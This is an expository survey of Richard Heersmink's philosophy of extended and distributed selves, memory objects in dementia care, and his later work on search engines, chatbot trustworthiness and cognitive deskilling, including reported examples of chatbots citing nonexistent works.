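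Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, argues that no plausible account of identity over time allows the self to extend. By 2022 Heersmink had a position that avoids this objection, though he doesn't present it as a reply to Harris. Following Schechtman, he asks what makes someone the person they are, and treats this as a different question from what makes them the same person at two times. This partly retreats from his 2016 position, when he presented the argument as one about persistence over time.

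Giulia Piredda and Laura Candiotto objected that Heersmink's account focused too much on function and too little on feeling. He did discuss emotion in 2017, using the example of a wedding ring worn by someone whose partner has died. Giovanna Colombetti and Tom Roberts see the ring as part of what makes up the wearer's love, but Heersmink suggested that it extends an emotional memory rather than the emotion alone.

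He gave feeling a larger place in *Varieties of Artifacts* (2021), also from La Trobe, which distinguishes four kinds of artifact:

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied | Feels like an extension of the user's body | A hammer |
| Perceptual | Corrects or improves the senses | Glasses |
| Cognitive | Helps with a mental task | A map |
| Affective | Changes how someone feels | A song |

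The kinds of artifact overlap because they depend on how people use an object. A blind person's cane is both an embodied and a perceptual artifact. Evocative objects are cognitive artifacts that are often affective too. For example, a graduation photograph can help someone remember the day and feel the pride again. Heersmink takes his definition of affective artifacts from Piredda.

Other philosophers offer narrative accounts that don't depend on his second step. Leuenberger, in *A Narrative Pattern-Theory of the Self*, treats the self as a cluster of interacting elements, including the body, emotions, relationships and belongings. On this account, people use their life stories to connect these elements and decide which ones define who they are. A mug could then matter to who its owner is without being part of her memory. This seems closer to what people in the home studies said about their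 things.

In *Narrative self-constitution as embodied practice*, Miyahara and Tanaka (2023) argue that habits shape both the person a life story is about and the perspective from which that person tells it. For example, someone who moves to a country where people take off their shoes indoors soon does so without thinking. By contrast, Heersmink, following Menary, treats bodily experience mainly as material for the story.

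### Preserving identity in dementia

People add and remove objects as their lives change, so their belongings develop along with their life stories. Heersmink devoted a 2020 paper to how people shape their surroundings in this way. In 2022, at Monash, he applied the idea to people who are losing their memories.

In *Preserving Narrative Identity for Dementia Patients* (2022), Heersmink describes how Alzheimer's disease usually affects a person's life story. People first lose the ability to form new memories of experiences, then lose older ones, and finally forget facts about their own past. He cites research linking this loss of identity to lower well-being, independently of general cognitive decline.

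He proposes that people with dementia stay at home for as long as possible and, if they have to move, recreate as much of their home as they can in the nursing home. He also recommends wearable cameras, life story books, video biographies and "memory boxes", which are display cabinets of personal objects beside the door of a resident's room. His more speculative suggestions include virtual reality. Earlier, in 2017, he praised a museum in Aarhus, Denmark, where a guide in 1950s clothes welcomes people with Alzheimer's disease to a room furnished in the style of that decade.

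Heersmink describes Mary, an 80-year-old with moderate dementia, whose life story book contained her wedding album, an invitation and telegrams from relatives and friends. Her sister found it hard to believe how much Mary had remembered. He also cites a meta-analysis in which life story books consistently improved autobiographical memory, mood and well-being. He reports that patients who had reviewed pictures from wearable cameras still remembered the photographed events better six months later than events they had recorded in a diary.

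The book helps Mary whether or not it is part of her. Heersmink thinks his view creates a stronger obligation to provide such help than the view of the psychiatrist Julian Hughes does. Hughes regards people with dementia as embodied agents embedded in their surroundings, but this already gives carers a good reason to preserve those surroundings.

A theory that bases identity on memory can also have troubling implications for people who have lost most of their memories. Fuchs (2020), in *Embodiment and personal identity in dementia*, warns that theories in Locke's tradition threaten to deny that people with severe dementia are persons. He bases selfhood on bodily self-awareness and the memory held in the body. Carter, in *The Person as Environmentally Integrated*, opposes the common view that dementia destroys the person, and distinguishes losing one's identity from losing one's personhood.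 On this view, someone who lost only their identity would still have strong claims to justice.

Heersmink's distinctions give him a partial defence. He holds that a minimal self remains throughout the disease, so a person who has lost their life story still has experiences. But he also describes persons as beings who can reason about themselves, and people in the last stage of the disease may not fit that description.

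### Damage, privacy and manipulation

If an object is part of a person, damaging it harms that person. Clark wrote in 1997 that destroying Otto's notebook would be "harm to the person", and meant this as literally as possible. Heersmink's *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement* (2017, online 2015) examines the moral status of cognitive artifacts and their relation to personal identity. In *Distributed selves* he concludes that people shouldn't interfere with one another's diaries, photo albums and lifelogs, or move people with Alzheimer's disease out of homes they have arranged to suit themselves.

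In 2020 Heersmink went further and wrote that objects which are part of the self have the same moral status as its biological parts. That is too strong, given that he treats integration and dependency as matters of degree. Deleting Jones's notes would destroy the only record he has of much of his life, while the mug's owner would probably keep her memories of London if it broke. Both wrongs can also be explained without treating the object as part of anyone, since Jones would lose access to his past and the mug's owner would lose something she loved.

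Heersmink's 2024 chapter with Clowes and Smart is about mental privacy, manipulation and agency. If Otto's notebook contains his beliefs, someone who reads it without permission is reading part of his mind, and someone who changes an address in it changes what he believes. Both would be wrong anyway, but the extended mind thesis gives a reason to treat them as more serious than snooping or tampering with property. People usually store lifelogs online, where others could read or change them without the owner noticing.

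Heersmink's view of false records has changed. In 2016 he considered what would happen if someone's lifelog came to include pictures of events they never experienced. He wasn't very worried, because ordinary memories are often wrong too, and he read Schechtman as requiring only that a life story be consistent with the laws of nature. In 2022 he wrote that a grossly inaccurate story can't constitute someone's identity. The later view gives him a much better reason to object to manipulation, since enough false pictures could damage the self even if all the real ones survived.

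### The book and the handbook chapter

Heersmink has a book manuscript on these ideas, *Selves with distributed narratives*. He gave an invited talk under that title at the University of Sussex in March 2025 and another in June 2026. As of mid-2026, his Tilburg University profile lists no book of that name among his recent publications. It does list a chapter, "Memory and technology: Historical and developmental perspectives", as in press for an Oxford handbook of the philosophy of memory edited by André Sant'Anna and Carl Craver.

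## Search engines, chatbots and human skills

Diaries and photo albums help people keep memories they might otherwise lose. Since 2016 Heersmink has also written about whether relying on technology can instead weaken people's abilities. He was sceptical at first but took the idea more seriously once chatbots appeared.

### The Google effect and the value of skills

The writer Nicholas Carr and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield had argued that people who look everything up store less in memory and so know less. They relied partly on experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in 2011, in which participants had to remember trivia such as "An ostrich eye is bigger than its brain". Participants recalled a statement less well when they expected it to remain available on a computer, though they often remembered where to find it. Psychologists call this the Google effect.

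In *The Internet, Cognitive Enhancement, and the Values of Cognition*, Heersmink (2016) replied that these experiments couldn't support such strong conclusions. The participants were 46 Harvard undergraduates, and they used folders on a laboratory computer, not Google or the Web. Most of what people look up also matters more to them than trivia. Someone who will be late if they get a train time wrong has a good reason to remember it. Heersmink thought the Internet very likely changes memory, but said nobody yet knew how.

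In the second half of the paper he asks how to judge such changes. He argues that skills like navigating, calculating and remembering are both valuable in themselves and useful for other things. In terms of usefulness, he thinks being able to find, compare and evaluate online information now usually matters more than remembering a large number of facts. He concludes that using the Internet as an external memory benefits education, navigation, journalism and scholarship overall. That conclusion is itself a value judgement about the Internet's effects, so it is in tension with his demand for better evidence before anyone makes such judgements.

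He repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Claims that the Internet damages our memory and cognition may be unfounded* (2017), a post for LSE Business Review. He largely agreed with the journalist Clive Thompson that people have been losing old skills and gaining new ones since Socrates' time, and have benefited overall. But he added that someone who values a skill for its own sake may not accept new skills as compensation for losing it, and that society needs to debate which skills it wants to keep.

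His next papers were about using such tools well. One from 2018 is about the intellectual virtues, the character traits of a good inquirer, that people need when they use search engines. According to Heersmink's CV, it had 117 citations on Google Scholar by 2024, more than any of his other papers about the Internet. His papers with Knight on Internet use in exams and with Gillett on navigation systems are also about using these tools well.

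### Chatbots as tools and as "quasi-others"

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (2024), Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues ask how people form beliefs from chatbot output and when they should trust it. They discuss the free version of ChatGPT available in 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5, and Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini.

They classify LLMs as cognitive artifacts with two unusual features. First, an LLM is a single program that can do many things, including translating, summarising, writing code and answering questions. A phone can do many things too, but largely because it runs many programs. Second, LLMs can take over much of the work. A word processor helps a person spell and rearrange the text they write, whereas a chatbot can produce an entire essay from one short request. In this respect, a chatbot is closer to the calculator in Heersmink's earlier work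 than to the sheet of paper.

People also tend to treat a chatbot as what the philosopher Don Ihde called a "quasi-other", something more than an object but less than an animal or a person. ChatGPT's answers appeared word by word, as if someone were typing. ChatGPT and Bard both paused before answering, called themselves "I" and could handle follow-up questions. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that LaMDA, the model behind Bard, was conscious. Heersmink and colleagues say that current LLMs are not conscious and don't have minds. But they think it is hard not to see them as human to some extent, and that people who do so trust them more. For the claim about trust, they cite a 2020 survey of chatbot research, which is older than ChatGPT.

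### Easy to use but hard to see into

The central part of the paper distinguishes several meanings of "transparency". Reflective transparency, which has two parts, is the degree to which a user can know how a system works and what data its developers trained it on.

| Kind of transparency | What the user can do | ChatGPT and Bard in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Concentrate on the task and forget the tool | High, after some practice |
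| Informational | Understand the answers | High for most answers |
| Reflective: data | Know what text the system learned from | Low, since neither company disclosed it |
| Reflective: algorithmic | Know why the system gave a particular answer | Low, even for experts |

The idea of transparency in use comes from Martin Heidegger, who observed that an experienced carpenter focuses on the nail and hardly notices the hammer. People notice a tool again when it fails, such as when a computer mouse's battery runs out. Heersmink and colleagues think a chatbot can have a similar effect when it gives an obviously false answer. The user stops, wonders what went wrong and may start to doubt the earlier answers. Unlike a dead battery, however, a false answer is noticeable only to someone who already knows the subject.

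In August 2023 Heersmink asked both ChatGPT and Bard for a short essay defending the extended mind, with references. ChatGPT's references included an article by a "B. Hutchinson", and Bard's included a book by "J. Sutton" and "P. Levy". Neither work exists. The names were probably garbled versions of Edwin Hutchins, John Sutton and Neil Levy. Heersmink had worked with both Sutton and Levy and would easily have noticed the mistake, but a student new to the subject would have had little reason to suspect it.

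He also asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. The published article gives two wrong answers from March 2023, 1802 in a footnote and 1815 in the main text. Both are nearly 300 years after Leonardo's death. Google's answer was 1503. When Heersmink asked ChatGPT again in July, it gave 1502, and the article concludes that it had "learned from its mistakes", perhaps through users' feedback. But if ChatGPT did give both wrong dates, its answers already varied in March, so one good answer in July is weak evidence of learning.

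One person ran these trials, mostly on subjects he knew well, and they don't measure how often the chatbots were wrong. Heersmink and colleagues accept that most answers were correct. The trials also left out the paid version of ChatGPT, which already used a stronger model, GPT-4.

In 2023 ChatGPT correctly named Marie Curie as the first woman to win a Nobel Prize but gave no source, even when Heersmink asked for one. The main chatbots can now search the Web and link to the pages they draw on, so users can check many answers they once had to take on trust. But users still can't learn from a link what text a model was trained on, or why it produced one answer and not another. These chatbots are also much less likely to get a simple date wrong, but as mistakes become rarer, users may check less often and miss more of those that remain.

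### Matching trust to reliability

Heersmink and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is the user's willingness to accept what a chatbot produces. A trustworthy chatbot is good at its task and makes clear to users what it can and can't do. Ideally people would trust a chatbot exactly as much as it deserves, but the combination of features in the table makes this difficult. Users lack the information they need to judge reliability because reflective transparency is low, and they have little reason to look for it because the conversation is so easy.

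Heersmink and colleagues compare deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a novice deciding which expert to believe. Most people can't evaluate a climate model, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that they can still consider how good an expert's arguments seem, whether other experts agree, how those experts rate the person, and the person's track record and possible biases. Heersmink and colleagues think such clues work less well for chatbots. ChatGPT had done well in legal and medical exams, but an LLM's reliability depends on how well its training data cover a subject, and users can't see what the data cover or what biases they contain. Specialists can check individual answers, but nobody fully understands why a given request produces a given answer, so no expert can vouch for the whole system as an engineer might vouch for a thermometer.

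The point about track records seems too strong. Patients can judge a surgeon by results without knowing which textbooks the surgeon read, and researchers can test a chatbot on thousands of questions without seeing its training data. Hidden training data are a more serious problem for questions that nobody has tested, because users can't tell whether the chatbot will answer them as well as the tested ones.

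The other half of the argument is about testimony, which is what people learn by being told. Some philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, hold that people may believe an intelligible statement unless they have a reason to doubt it, because intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source. Others think that people need positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. Heersmink and colleagues think a chatbot can mislead people on either view, so they don't choose between them. Its answers are intelligible although no rational source produced them. They are also fluent and sound confident, which people ordinarily take as evidence that a speaker is reliable. This account of how trust goes wrong is plausible, but they offer it only as a suggestion and didn't measure how much anyone trusted a chatbot.

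### Remedies and their cost

Heersmink and colleagues recommend that users compare chatbots' answers with other sources, but they don't want to leave the problem to users alone. They ask developers to publish more about their models and training data, and note that every major company had failed a 2023 transparency assessment. They also want chatbots to link to sources when they present something as true, indicate how confident users can be in an answer, and remind users that they are dealing with a statistical model. Research on what happens inside neural networks might eventually allow experts to vouch for them.

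A conversation full of warnings and links flows less easily, and an easy conversation is part of what makes a chatbot useful. Heersmink and colleagues advise developers to balance these measures against ease of conversation but don't say how. The conflict is narrower than they suggest, because publishing a description of the training data doesn't interrupt a conversation.

The proposals would make people and chatbots less closely integrated, as measured by Heersmink's eight dimensions of integration. Two of those dimensions are trust and transparency in use, and a chatbot scores higher on them when its user never questions it than when the user has to keep checking its answers elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the earlier framework, but it means close integration isn't always desirable.

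Heersmink and colleagues call LLMs cognitive artifacts but don't say that they extend the mind. The label leaves that question open, since a timetable on a station wall is also a cognitive artifact. By Heersmink's earlier definitions, the answer would probably depend on how someone uses a chatbot. Developing an argument over a long exchange involves the reciprocal flow of information that he associates with close integration, while requesting an essay and handing it in involves only the two-way flow that occurs with a calculator. The 2024 paper doesn't apply his dimensions of integration to either case.

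The paper's recommendations are for developers, and it doesn't discuss legislation or catastrophic risks from AI. This doesn't mean that Heersmink has no view on those topics or thinks them unimportant.

### Do chatbots weaken skills?

Heersmink (2024) warned in *Use of large language models might affect our cognitive skills*, a comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that LLMs could impoverish people's own writing and thinking because they produce sophisticated text or code from very little input. He called for a better understanding of these effects and a decision about whether people want them. According to *The hidden costs for your brain from using ChatGPT*, an article from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, he compares the concern to the ancient Greek worry that writing would weaken memory.

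Heersmink's tone in 2024 was more worried than in 2017, when he wrote that the alarm about the Internet seemed unfounded. The two positions are compatible, since in 2024 he described a possible effect and again asked for research. The technology had also changed. A search engine saves people from remembering facts, while a chatbot can do the writing for them. People who take a finished text from a chatbot skip the back-and-forth between writer and page, which Heersmink had used as an example of close integration.

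Tilburg University lists press comments by Heersmink on large language models (LLMs) and cognition in September 2023 and on deskilling in June 2024. In March 2026 he gave an invited online seminar at the University of Exeter, *Large language models and cognitive deskilling*. In July 2026 he spoke on *The ethics of large language models and cognitive deskilling* at *LLMs as Mirror, Colleague, Rival*, a Tilburg symposium he helped organise. Tilburg's listings for the two talks contain no abstracts, so they don't include his conclusions.

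Research on whether AI will make people "stupid" is still at an early stage. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) recommend separating skills from basic cognitive abilities when studying this question. Heersmink's warning is about skills, and people could become worse at writing without a decline in basic abilities.

The best-known study comes from the MIT Media Lab, where college students wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. RTÉ reports that the ChatGPT users had lower brain activity and were less likely to question what they were given, and that this was still true at a follow-up four months later. According to a passage from the study quoted in Neon Vagabond's blog post *Seriously?*, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The difference is large, but people remember little of a text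 they didn't write, and their brains may be less active when a machine does most of the writing. The quotation test shows that the students absorbed less of one essay, but not that they became worse writers.

A field experiment in Turkey comes closer to testing a skill. Hamsa Bastani's team at the Wharton School randomly assigned about 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to tutor them, or without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. The students were still learning the material, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can keep people from acquiring a skill. Deskilling, in which people lose a skill they already have, is harder to demonstrate.

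Whether AI helps or harms a person's thinking may also depend on when they use it. Time (2026) describes a study in which participants with enough time did worse if they used AI early, partly because they remembered less and settled too soon on the model's framing of the problem. Those who thought the issue through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views.

Others doubt there is much to worry about. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* draws on Andy Clark, who holds that brains have always offloaded work to tools and that "the brain is unconcerned about where and how things get done". On this view, relying on Google Maps isn't inherently wrong. Clark may be right about brains, but this doesn't answer Heersmink's point that people can value a skill for its own sake. For example, a person may want to be able to write well even if a chatbot would do it faster.

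The evidence on older technology mostly supports his caution in 2016. According to a feature in Nature, researchers see no convincing evidence that digital technology broadly harms memory, although people who navigate by GPS seem worse at recalling routes. So the clearest loss is in the skill that the device replaces. If chatbots follow the same pattern, they are more likely to weaken people's writing than their thinking in general.

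Sam Gilbert, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Nautilus that proper controlled experiments on the dangers of chatbots would be tricky to run. A convincing test of deskilling would probably have to measure the same people's unaided work over several years, and researchers would probably struggle to keep a comparison group away from chatbots for that long.

In the same article, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij describes a possible "downward spiral", in which professionals who rely on chatbots lose the expertise they need to spot the chatbots' errors. This would link Heersmink's two concerns because, according to the 2024 paper, people can recognise a false answer only if they already know the subject. If heavy use erodes that knowledge, the longer people depend on a chatbot, the harder they will find it to judge how much to trust it.
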